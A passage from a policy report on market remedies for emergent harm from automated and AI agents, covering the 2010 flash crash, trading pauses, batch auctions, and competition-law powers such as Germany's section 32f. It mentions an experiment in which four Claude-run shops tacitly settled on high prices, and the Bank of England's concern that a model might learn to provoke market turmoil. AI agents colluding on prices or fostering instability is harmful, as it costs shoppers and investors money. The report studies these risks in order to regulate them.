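The Perth rule may also have made coordination easier, because each firm could see exactly what the others had charged and had a fixed time to respond. But the rule had been in force for years before the Thursday pattern emerged, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Byrne and de Roos did not compare Perth with a similar city without the rule. They describe companies learning from one another, which does not require pricing software.

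| Place | Price increases | Price cuts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, since 2026 | Once a day, at noon | Any time | Petrol margins up 5–6 cents within two weeks, during a fuel crisis |
| Austria, since 2011 | Once a day | Any time | Mixed |
| Perth, since 2001 | Once a day, fixed the day before | Once a day, fixed the day before | Coordination and margins grew years after the rule began |

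None of these cases supports the claim that limiting price changes to once a day reliably lowers prices. They are weaker evidence about how such a limit would affect AI agents, because none of the studies compares stations that use pricing software with stations that do not.

A government could find out more by introducing a timing rule in some regions before others. If margins rose by 6 cents where the rule applied and by 4 cents elsewhere, the rule would account for only about 2 cents. The evaluators would also need to know which stations use pricing software. They could no longer rely on all the signs of software use that Assad and colleagues used, because the noon rule changed how often every German station adjusts its price. They would have to classify stations by their behaviour before April 2026, or require stations to disclose their software.

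## Field evidence from stock exchanges

Stock exchanges collect the kind of record that the petrol studies lacked. They store the time of every trade and the account behind it, so researchers can reconstruct what each group of automated traders did when a market failed. Exchanges can also stop trading within seconds, and regulators have spent more than a decade testing rules that change how automated traders interact.

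### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then recovered almost all of them within fifteen minutes. No news explained the fall. It began in the E-mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) later analysed the trades of more than 15,000 accounts.

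Investors had been nervous all day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

Tying sales to volume was risky because volume can rise even when no new investor wants to buy. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If other traders passed those contracts among themselves and volume doubled, the program would try to sell 3,600. The joint report describes a 14-second period in which high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

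These traders could absorb very little of the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active accounts of this kind never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, investors with longer horizons sold about 34,000 more contracts than similar investors bought. Other traders bought most of these extra contracts and sold shares in New York to offset their risk, which spread the fall to the stock market.

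By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software then stopped E-mini trades for five seconds, while letting traders enter and cancel orders. The price stabilised when trading resumed, and soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling. The consulting company Accenture dropped from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later.

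The high-frequency traders behaved as usual. The relationship between their buying and the price was statistically much the same during the fall as on the previous three days. The selling program also followed its owner's instructions. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". On this account, the crash was an emergent harm that arose because automated selling exceeded what the other traders were willing to hold.

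### How much one trader explains

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. The US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he planned to cancel in order to mislead other traders. On the day of the crash, his program kept four to six very large sell orders just above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini.

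Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He also admitted contributing to the imbalance of orders on the day of the crash. Prosecutors had originally brought 22 charges with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. But the judge sentenced him to one year of home detention because he had cooperated extensively and had already spent four months in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

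Sarao's guilt does not establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini order at millisecond intervals and considered it highly unlikely that he did. On other days, large imbalances among orders as far from the market price as his had almost no effect on later prices. In their view, Waddell & Reed's sales and the nervous market were enough to explain the crash, and neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen that his orders would set off a crash.

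The timing also leaves Sarao's role uncertain. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, shortly before the steepest part of the fall. Cancelling them should have reduced the apparent pressure to sell, although the orders might already have driven some buyers away. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because they do not know how other firms' programs responded to orders far from the current price. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* adds another possible cause. Traders normally keep prices in different markets aligned by buying in the cheaper one and selling in the other, and this activity may have broken down.

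Conduct-based enforcement found and stopped an offender, but only five years after the crash. A law against spoofing would not have prevented Waddell & Reed from selling too fast. If one man's fake orders could erase about $1 trillion in share value for a few minutes, that would be another reason to make the market less fragile.

### Price bands and pauses for single stocks

The SEC was designing trading pauses for individual stocks in May 2010, before it had found the cause of that month's flash crash. The current US system, Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, typically 5% in either direction. A stock with an average price of $40 can trade between $38 and $42. If orders push the price to the edge of the band, traders have up to 15 seconds to bring it back, or trading stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction (Moise,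 2023). The short wait is meant to filter out momentary shortages of orders, and the auction lets a price change go ahead if there is a good reason for it.

The system had a difficult test on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the start of trading. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses. Of these, 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Those 327 products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

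Safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the opening of nearly half of the shares these funds held. Traders usually buy a fund when it is cheaper than its shares, which pushes its price back up. This is much riskier when they cannot see what the shares are worth or sell them, so the delays helped to cause the price falls that triggered the funds' own trading pauses. But the delays are only part of the explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

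A poor choice of starting price caused some of the pauses. If a fund did not trade in the opening auction, the system based its first band on the midpoint of the earliest buy and sell quotes. For example, if a fund closed at $30 and its first quotes the next day were $20 and $30, the band was centred on $25, so a sale at the previous day's price looked like a jump of 20%. A later amendment used the previous closing price instead. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that the number of pauses fell by more than 75%.

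The evidence on whether trading pauses calm a market is mixed. When exchanges asked to make the US system permanent, they cited an analysis by SEC economists that found evidence of lower volatility, but only with some methods (SEC, *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan*, 2019). *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared pauses on Nasdaq with similar price movements before the rule existed. It found that traders worked out a better price during a pause, but afterwards prices were more volatile and it was harder to trade without moving them.

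Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a more favourable conclusion using the 500 largest companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. A simple comparison makes pauses look harmful, because they happen when important news has already made a stock volatile. Tokyo's rules offer a way around this problem because the exchange sets limits in yen, so the percentage change that triggers a pause depends on the share price. For example, a ¥30 limit pauses trading in a ¥1,000 share after a 3% move and in a ¥1,500 share after a 2% move. Similar news can therefore trigger a pause in one stock but not another, for reasons unrelated to how volatile the stocks are.

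Using these differences, they estimated that a pause reduces volatility over the next half hour by about 31% and narrows the gap between buying and selling prices. During a pause, traders submitted many orders against the initial price movement, and about 14% of that movement had reversed by the time trading resumed. The benefit was smaller for volatile stocks whose prices had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

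Hautsch and Horvath's estimate includes changes in how traders behave because they know a pause is possible, whereas Kasahara and Yamada estimate the effect of one more pause in a market that already has the rule. Most of the Tokyo pauses delayed the morning opening rather than interrupting trading, so they are better evidence for giving traders more time to respond to overnight news than for stopping a sudden crash.

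Even the five-second pause in 2010 may not have caused the recovery on its own. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades had been arriving up to 90 seconds late, which gave traders outdated prices. Shortly after the pause, the system began to label these reports as late, which may also have brought buyers back.

### Halting the whole market

China introduced a market-wide halt on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. On 7 January it fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening. Its loss reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed, which closed the market less than half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

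Economists call the likely problem the magnet effect. Suppose an investor needs cash today and the index is down 5%. A further fall of two percentage points would close the market until tomorrow, so it makes sense to sell immediately. If many investors reason this way, their sales cause the closure they fear. Subrahmanyam described this effect theoretically in 1994. Kasahara and Yamada cite two later studies that found evidence of it, Cho et al. (2003) and Chen et al. (2024).

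The Chinese case fits the theory but does not prove it. Investors were also worried about the economy and a weakening currency, and share prices fell much further that month after the halt rule ended. The rule may have made two bad days worse without being the main reason for the selling.

The United States leaves more room between its limits. Falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 each stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market. During the pandemic in March 2020, the index reached the 7% limit on four days but never the 13% limit. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only four halts in one month, when the US Federal Reserve was also taking emergency measures. The comparison with China suggests that the second limit should be far enough from the first that traders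 don't rush to sell before the market reaches it.

### Removing the reward for being first

Trading pauses deal with rare emergencies, but *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) criticises how exchanges work on an ordinary day. Most exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time in order of arrival, which rewards firms for being slightly faster than their rivals.

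Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a fund, and one of them offers to sell it at $100.00. The E-mini then jumps, and the fund is suddenly worth $100.10. The seller tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy. Its message arrives first only one time in ten, and the other nine times it loses 10 cents a share. To cover such losses, it has to charge ordinary investors more. Every firm also has a reason to spend money on faster connections, although all ten would be just as evenly matched if none of them did.

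Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, which would make being slightly faster worth very little. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A seller that is a ten-thousandth of a second slower than its rivals would be caught with an outdated price only if news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, which is 0.1% of the time. Even then, the nine buyers would have to outbid one another, so the price would rise towards $100.10.

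The flash crash study supports part of this argument. Over the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made 34% of the purchases that accepted an existing offer. Their share was 58% just before a price rise and 15% immediately after. Kirilenko and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with fast traders taking outdated offers, but they had data only on completed trades, so they could not see who had tried to take an offer and failed.

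In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used London Stock Exchange messages that included unsuccessful attempts to trade or cancel. They found about one race per minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index. The typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and races made up about 20% of trading volume. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

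The cost to any one investor is small, roughly 0.005%, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Across the world's stock markets, however, the paper estimates that the total is around $5 billion a year. It also estimates that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. This second estimate assumes that firms would not find another way to profit from their speed, and only an exchange that changed its rules could test it.

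A few exchanges have tried short delays. IEX, an American exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second. This gives it time to update certain orders whose prices follow the wider market before a faster trader can take advantage of the old prices. The delay alone would not end a race, because if every message waited equally long, the fastest firm would still come first.

In 2015, TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, began delaying most orders that would trade immediately by one to three milliseconds, but let market makers cancel their offers without delay. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) concluded that fast market makers used this time to withdraw offers after seeing trades on other exchanges, at other investors' expense. The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that market-wide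 trading costs changed. TSX Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

In March 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading, providing a rare test of what happens when auctions are removed. But the change came during the pandemic's market turmoil, so simply comparing the months before and after would reveal little about the effect of the auctions. The evidence that speed races cost investors money is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular delay or auction would save them money.

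### Proposals for trading by AI agents

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI could lead firms to hold similar investments and react the same way to a shock. It also said that a model might learn that market turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely. The committee planned to monitor these risks and did not propose new trading rules at that stage.

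India's securities regulator issued rules in February 2025 on automated trading by private investors. Each algorithm must be registered with an exchange, and each order must carry the identifier of the algorithm behind it. The exchange must be able to block all orders from any one algorithm. If users cannot see how an algorithm makes decisions, its provider must register it again whenever the logic changes.

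The rules cover automated trading in general, and the last requirement would be awkward for an agent that runs on a language model. The AI company could update the model and change how the agent trades without the trading firm changing its code. Blocking one algorithm would do little if hundreds of separately registered agents all sold because they relied on the same model or news. An identifier for the underlying model would help an exchange notice when those agents share a model.

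According to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, US exchanges concluded that their price bands, an existing structural remedy, needed no adjustment for 2025, but they are working on bands for overnight trading. Overnight bands could matter for AI agents, which can trade when few people are available to intervene.

### Which lessons apply to other AI agents

An automatic pause can be useful before anyone knows what went wrong. A company could stop its purchasing agents from placing orders if their spending suddenly rose to ten times the normal level. But the Tokyo pauses helped because other traders used the time to place opposing orders, so a pause for purchasing agents would need a person, or a system with different information, to review the orders. The company would also need a sensible definition of normal spending, or it could repeat the mistake of 24 August 2015 and stop agents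 that were working properly.

Waddell & Reed's program suggests that an agent should not treat activity as evidence of demand if that activity may come from other agents reacting to its own actions. A seller could limit its sales per minute and stop when the price falls too far, instead of setting its pace by volume alone.

Batching could help wherever agents compete to be first, such as when booking medical appointments or concert tickets. A booking site could collect requests for one minute and then hold a lottery, so faster agents would have no advantage. Batching would not help if every agent wanted the same appointment, as in the trucking simulation, where most agents initially preferred the same few carriers.

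None of these rules would do much about the four shops, whose prices are high but stable. A price band might even protect the high price. A 5% band would block a cut from 2.05 to 1.50, a fall of 27%, even though shoppers need that kind of competition.

Other lessons depend on how exchanges are organised. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so a single pause stopped it. When shares trade in several places, a halt in one may send traders to another. *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* by Clapham, Gomber and Panz examines this problem. US price bands avoid it by applying to every exchange at once. On the open internet, nobody could impose such a pause on every agent.

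Exchanges also keep accurate time and detailed records. Batch auctions need one operator to decide which orders belong to which interval, and the London study was possible only because the exchange had kept even the failed messages. Agents from different companies usually have neither a common clock nor shared logs. Finally, exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did after the flash crash. But stopping an agent five seconds after it has published a trade secret or deleted the only copy of a file won't undo the damage.

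## Break-ups and market powers that need no infringement

An exchange can change the rules for its own members, but most markets have no operator with that authority, so somebody else needs the power to change their rules. A few competition authorities have a no-infringement power, which lets them do so even if nobody has broken the law. Britain has used such a power for more than twenty years. Germany introduced one in 2023, and its first case has stalled.

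### How a British market investigation works

The test in the Enterprise Act 2002 is whether any feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. A feature can be part of the market's structure, such as a small number of sellers, or the conduct of sellers or customers, lawful or not.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) normally starts with a market study. If it reasonably suspects a harmful feature, it can refer the market to a group of independent panel members for a full investigation. The group can demand documents, and it publishes provisional findings so that companies can respond before the final report. Time limits introduced in 2014 allow 12 months for the study, 18 for the investigation and 6 for putting remedies in place, or three years in total. Extensions can add ten months.

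If the group finds a harmful feature, it must look for as comprehensive a solution as is reasonable and practicable. Remedies range from rules about what sellers publish to a compulsory sale. Companies can challenge the decision before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which checks whether the authority acted lawfully, fairly and rationally but does not decide the case afresh.

For the four shops, investigators could point to the small number of sellers, the live feed of rivals' prices and how the agents react to it. They would still have to show that these features keep prices high and that their remedy would help, but they would not have to prove an agreement, an anticompetitive purpose or carelessness.

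### The sale of three airports

BAA, a private company, owned seven British airports, including Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted near London, and Edinburgh and Glasgow in Scotland. Owning them was legal, since the government had privatised the group as a single company in 1987. In March 2009 the Competition Commission, which then conducted market investigations, concluded that the seven airports did not compete with each other. BAA had 81% of London's runway capacity and served 62% of all UK passengers.

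The Commission ordered BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and either Edinburgh or Glasgow. BAA had already put Gatwick up for sale in 2008, during the investigation, and a new owner took over in 2009. The other sales took longer because BAA went to court. The tribunal overturned the decision because a panel member advised a pension fund with links to a possible buyer, which gave an appearance of bias. The Court of Appeal reinstated the decision in 2010. BAA then argued that circumstances had changed, but lost again in 2012. It sold Edinburgh that year and Stansted in 2013.

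The CMA, which replaced the Competition Commission in 2014, evaluated the remedy in *BAA airports* (2016). Its consultants, ICF, compared passenger numbers at the three airports with those at other UK airports before and after the sales, allowing for long-term trends and lasting differences between airports. The sold airports had 9–12% more passengers than the comparison predicted, or 25 to 34 million extra journeys by 2015. ICF valued the benefit to passengers at £295 million. BAA had spent £95 million on the sales, mostly on advisers and computer systems that let each airport operate alone.

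The CMA also collected evidence on how the change happened. BAA had steered business and long-haul flights to Heathrow, holiday flights to Gatwick and low-cost airlines to Stansted. Under separate owners, the airports began to compete for the same airlines. Ryanair told the CMA that BAA would probably not have given it the ten-year contract it got from Stansted. Heathrow won routes from Gatwick, which it had less reason to do when BAA owned both.

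The passenger figures are less certain than the range of 9–12% suggests. If a sold airport takes a million passengers from a comparison airport, the gap between the two grows by two million even though nobody takes an extra flight. Using Heathrow as a comparison, however, understates the benefit if Heathrow improved because it now had rivals. When ICF left out Heathrow and Glasgow, the estimate rose to as much as 15%. Lighter regulation of Gatwick and Stansted, which began in 2014, probably contributed to the passenger growth as well.

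The Commission had also expected up to two new runways in south-east England, and the government had approved none by 2016. An airline can threaten to leave an airport only if another has space, so the shortage of runways limited what the sales could achieve. Four of the 28 organisations and companies interviewed doubted that the remedies had done much for competition.

The CMA was judging its predecessor's work, so a second assessment would be valuable. The consultancy Oxera has also reported on the break-up, but Gatwick commissioned that report and is unlikely to be neutral about its own independence.

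The airports case is fairly good evidence that splitting up a company can help its customers. It is weaker evidence about emergent harm, because one owner controlled all the airports and had an obvious reason not to make them compete, whereas the four shops already have separate owners.

### Coordination between cement producers

The Competition Commission's January 2014 decision on cement and aggregates is a closer match. It found that Britain's three largest cement producers, Lafarge Tarmac, Cemex and Hanson, were coordinating. It did not allege an agreement or need to prove one.

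Cement is much the same whoever makes it, and a new plant is very expensive. The producers bought cement from one another and could follow the market through published sales figures, so each could tell fairly quickly when it was losing share. They also announced price rises in general letters to all their customers, so their rivals learned what they planned to charge. A producer that took a rival's customers could expect to lose some of its own in return. Market shares stayed stable, and profits held up even when construction slumped after the 2008 financial crisis.

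The Commission ordered Lafarge Tarmac to sell a cement plant to a new competitor, which would become the fifth producer. It also ordered Hanson to sell a plant that processes slag, a partial substitute for cement. It banned the general letters and required a delay of at least three months before producers could see new market data.

According to the price-war model, a fifth producer would not have been enough, because firms that set their prices once a year can sustain collusion even with about 20 sellers. Delaying the data by three months also changes little in that model. The delay may matter more in practice, because a producer that loses orders can no longer easily tell whether a rival has undercut it or builders need less cement. It could then start a price war by retaliating when no rival had undercut it.

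The effect on prices is hard to establish. The remedies covered the whole of Great Britain, so there was no unaffected region for comparison. Two other changes could also have affected prices. Ownership changed again in 2015, when Lafarge merged with its competitor Holcim and the Irish company CRH bought most of Lafarge Tarmac, and construction was recovering. The case shows that an authority can act against tacit collusion, but not that its remedies lowered prices.

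The information remedy would be harder to apply in the town with four shops, because shoppers rely on the same posted prices as competitors. Cement buyers negotiate privately, so each still gets its own quote when market data are delayed. A regulator could instead restrict automated access to the shops' prices, though a shop could still send someone to check competitors' prices.

### Germany's section 32f

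Germany's power is in section 32f of its Competition Act. Before the section was adopted, the law scholar Heike Schweitzer told parliament that it would be a radical change, because the authority could until then order remedies only after finding an infringement. The Mannheim law professor Franck (2023) supported the new power as a way to close gaps left by ordinary enforcement and industry-specific rules.

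The original law, published as Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen und anderer Gesetze* (2023), had three stages:

1. The Federal Cartel Office investigates an industry and publishes a report, ideally within 18 months.
2. It issues a decision that competition has a significant and continuing malfunction, which its other powers would probably not fix.
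3. It orders remedies, ideally within 18 months of the report.

The law lists "uniform or coordinated behaviour" as one kind of malfunction, without requiring an agreement, so tacit collusion between pricing agents could qualify. Possible remedies include giving competitors access to data, opening technical standards and separating parts of a business. One listed remedy bans publishing information that makes it easier for firms to act in parallel.

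Two conditions would exclude the four shops. The malfunction must affect a nationwide market, several separate markets or competition across markets, so a single town is too small. It must also have lasted or kept recurring for three years, with no sign that it will probably end within the next two years. Similar cases across many towns might meet both conditions.

The rules on compulsory sales are stricter. The authority can order a sale only if the company is dominant or has been designated by the authority as being of paramount importance across markets, and only if milder remedies are impossible, less effective or more burdensome. The company need not sell for less than half of an independent valuation, and if the price is below the valuation, it receives half the difference. If a business valued at €100 million sells for €60 million, the company gets another €20 million. If the best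 offer is €40 million, it can keep the business. After a sale, the company generally cannot buy the business back for five years.

### The first case and the 2026 amendment

In March 2025 the Federal Cartel Office (Bundeskartellamt) opened its first case under section 32f, on wholesale fuel. Two companies, Argus Media and S&P Global, publish detailed daily prices that German fuel traders use as a reference. The Bundeskartellamt (2025) saw a risk that this detail helps sellers keep prices up through tacit collusion, or that individual traders manipulate the published prices. Its sector inquiry, begun in 2022, had found no sign of a specific violation.

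While the case was pending, parliament changed section 32f in the same package as the noon rule for petrol stations. The governing parties introduced the bill on 17 March 2026. A committee heard experts on 20 March and approved the bill on 25 March without altering its changes to section 32f. The governing parties and the Greens voted for it, while the AfD and the Left voted against it. The AfD nevertheless supported tougher competition law, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026).

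The final text, in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), has applied since 1 April. It merges the second and third stages, so the authority now finds a malfunction and orders remedies in one decision. It also drops the requirement that a company's conduct and importance contributed substantially to the problem, so the authority can impose any necessary remedy on "undertakings", meaning businesses. The limits on compulsory sales and the three-year condition remain. The new text also applies to cases that began before it took effect if the authority decides them afterwards, which includes the fuel case.

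The reasons given in the Bundestag bill for dropping the contribution requirement were speed and simplicity. The change also matters for emergent harm. In Lee's experiment, the shops that profited most undercut the price leader, so an authority would struggle to show that they had contributed substantially. Yet a remedy that left them out might not work.

The amendment did not help the authority in the fuel case. The authority had asked Argus and S&P Global who supplies them with prices, and the companies appealed. In April 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf ruled that they need not answer until the courts have decided the appeals. The law firm SZA sets out the reasoning in *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of 2026* (2026). The court doubted that the authority could issue binding requests at all in such a case, and it gave more weight to protecting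 journalistic sources than to enforcing section 32f. It also considered it wrong, even under the amended law, to make the two services remedy the problem, because they do not trade in fuel themselves.

The companies had already supplied anonymised data, which the court considered sufficient, according to MLex's *German court suspends information requests in wholesale fuel probe* (2026). The authority wanted names, perhaps because it is hard to tell from anonymous data whether one trader is manipulating the published price. But the services depend on voluntary reports, and traders may stop reporting if an authority can learn who they are.

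The authority suspended the case and appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, called the delay "very regrettable", according to MLex's *German watchdog stalls fuel investigation after court ruling* (2026). The court will hear the dispute on 23 February 2027, according to Schebitz (2026), in *BGH prüft Auskunftspflicht im Kraftstoffgroßhandel*. The hearing, almost two years after the authority opened the case, will address which questions it may ask.

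The Düsseldorf court's third objection could be a serious obstacle in AI cases. A company that sells pricing software or a live feed of competitors' prices usually does not compete in the market it serves. If the Federal Court of Justice agrees that such companies fall outside section 32f, the authority could order shops to stop using a feed but might be unable to order its supplier to change it. But the ruling is provisional, and the two services can invoke press freedom, which a software vendor normally cannot.

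### Remedies for lawful behaviour

Nine German business associations opposed the amendment in a joint statement, which the chambers of commerce published as DIHK's *Tightening of § 32 f GWB* (2026). They object that it allows sanctions for lawful behaviour. A company can avoid a fine by obeying the law, but it cannot know in advance whether the authority will find fault with its whole market. The associations expect companies to postpone investments once an inquiry begins, and they worry especially that newcomers might stay away, leaving the market less competitive. They think only parliament should redesign markets, and they criticise the loss of a separate court review before the authority can order remedies.

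Jeromin (2026) replies in *Fuel Markets in Crisis* that structural problems in concentrated markets often cannot be traced to any one firm's conduct. A test of individual contribution therefore does not suit a power meant for such problems, although the test did help keep remedies proportionate. Jeromin adds that companies can still go to court at both remaining stages, and that an appeal suspends the order. But one decision now contains both the diagnosis and the remedy, so its economic analysis has to be more robust.

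"Sanction" is a misleading word for these orders, because a company pays a fine only if it disobeys one, just as a petrol station is fined only if it breaks the noon rule. The associations also refer to compulsory sales without compensation, but the company keeps the proceeds and the law sets a minimum price. Their concern about predictability is more convincing, because Parliament announces a rule like the noon rule before it applies, whereas an order under section 32f can single out companies that followed every existing rule. The authority could reduce this uncertainty by publishing guidelines on when it will intervene and by trying milder remedies first.

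### Why the American proposals failed

In 1968 a task force appointed by President Johnson proposed a Concentrated Industries Act. It would have applied to industries with annual sales above $500 million in which four or fewer firms had at least 70% of the market. Courts would have reduced each large firm's share to 12% or less, so an industry would have needed at least nine firms. The task force was divided, and the legal scholar Robert Bork dissented.

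Senator Philip Hart introduced a broader bill, the Industrial Reorganization Act, in the early 1970s. It would have presumed monopoly power if a company's after-tax profit exceeded 15% of its net worth for five years in a row, if rivals had not competed substantially on price for three years, or if four or fewer companies made half of all sales. A company could have defended itself by proving that its position came only from valid patents, or that breaking it up would lose substantial economies of scale.

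Congress passed neither proposal. Economists such as Harold Demsetz argued that an industry can become concentrated because its best firms have lower costs. If one company finds a cheaper way to make steel, cuts its price and wins 60% of the market, its high profits and the industry's concentration are signs of success, and a break-up could raise costs. A second task force, appointed by President Nixon and led by the economist George Stigler, rejected deconcentration in 1969. Opponents also feared years of litigation and weaker American companies at a time of growing foreign competition.

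These objections are strongest against fixed thresholds. The British and German powers require the authority to show harm in a particular market and to choose a remedy that fits it. This answers Demsetz better but makes each case slower. An automatic rule for any market with four sellers could work quickly but would often be wrong.

### What happened when structure changed in other ways

The United States broke up its telephone monopoly through conduct-based enforcement. The Justice Department sued AT&T in November 1974 for illegally monopolising telecommunications. The company settled in 1982 without admitting wrongdoing, and on 1 January 1984 its local networks became seven independent companies. AT&T kept its long-distance business, its equipment factories and most of its research arm, Bell Labs.

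Before the break-up, the local companies bought most of their equipment from AT&T's factories, so outside inventors had little reason to develop anything for them. Using patent data, Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that the break-up increased both the amount and the variety of American innovation in telecommunications. Defenders of large companies often warn that a break-up will destroy research, and this finding is evidence against that. However, the result depends on how well the comparison separates the effect of the break-up from the rapid advances in computing and optical fibre in the 1980s, and patents are an imperfect measure of innovation.

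France changed its mobile market by licensing a new competitor. The authorities had first tried enforcement against the existing operators' conduct, and in 2005 they fined the three companies €534 million for exchanging information and dividing the market. But the operators still avoided cheap plans, as described in the opening example. Free Mobile received its licence in December 2009 and launched in January 2012 with plans at €2 and €19.99 a month.

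A simple example illustrates why its arrival made the others change course. Suppose each of the three operators has 100 customers and earns €20 a month from each. Forty of the 100 would switch to a cheap plan, which earns €10. If one operator alone offers it, that operator attracts 80 customers from its rivals and earns

60 × 20 + 120 × 10 = €2,400

instead of €2,000. But if all three offer one, each earns only 60 × 20 + 40 × 10 = €1,600, so all three do better by holding back. A newcomer that takes every price-sensitive customer reduces each operator to €1,200. If the three then offer cheap plans and each wins back 20 customers, each earns €1,400, so there is no longer any point in holding back.

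Marc Bourreau, Yutec Sun and Frank Verboven tested this explanation in a 2021 article in the *American Economic Review*. They estimated how customers choose between plans and calculated what each operator would have earned with and without a low-cost brand. They concluded that only a breakdown of tacit collusion could explain the new brands. Customers gained mainly from the wider choice of plans, and less from price cuts on existing ones. These estimates depend on the demand model, because nobody can observe what would have happened in France without a fourth operator.

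This is the best evidence in this group that adding a seller can end tacit collusion. It also fits Collina and colleagues' theory of independent sellers, because Free wanted to win customers quickly and had no expensive plans to protect.

### Too slow for a harm that takes weeks

| Case | First step | Later milestone | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| French mobile | Licence, December 2009 | Free's launch, January 2012 | 2 years |
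| British cement | Start of investigation, January 2012 | Decision, January 2014 | 2 years |
| BAA airports | Start of investigation, 2007 | Sales, 2009 to 2013 | 2 to 6 years |
| German fuel prices | Sector inquiry, 2022 | No remedy by December 2026 | More than 4 years so far |
| Bell System | Lawsuit, November 1974 | Break-up, January 1984 | 9 years |

Lee's four Claude shops usually agreed on a price within 15 rounds. If each round took a day, shoppers would face the high price after about two weeks, but it would not count as a continuing malfunction under section 32f until three years had passed. By then the shops would probably have replaced their models several times. A remedy that prescribed a particular mix of models would be out of date before it took effect, while a limit on price changes or data feeds could still apply to the new models.

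These powers could therefore address a high price that lasts for years, but not a crash or security breach that is over within days. They might still help against the next one, since the German law covers recurring malfunctions and an authority that had studied one episode could require a marketplace to install a pause or a checkpoint before another. A credible threat can also work faster than an order, as BAA's early decision to sell Gatwick suggests.

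The costs are easier to measure than the benefits. BAA's £95 million cost came early and appeared in its accounts, while the £295 million benefit to passengers is estimated from a statistical comparison. On these figures the sales were worthwhile, but the affected airports served 65 million passengers a year. Four shops in one town would be too small a market to justify an investigation of several years, so an authority would have to examine many similar markets together.

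Break-ups are also hard to undo deliberately, but they do not always last. SBC, one of the seven local telephone companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. In October 2025, Free and two other French operators made a joint offer for most of SFR, the fourth operator. The deal would have returned the country to three operators. Preserving a new structure requires decades of merger control.

A rule about data or timing is easier to reverse than a break-up, and an authority can introduce it in some places first. Under a 2024 British law, the CMA can trial some remedies before making them final. For example, an authority could delay pricing agents' feed of competitors' prices for three months in half of a group of similar towns. If prices fell only in those towns, it could extend the delay, and if they rose there, it could end the delay the same day.

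## Dependence on a few AI providers

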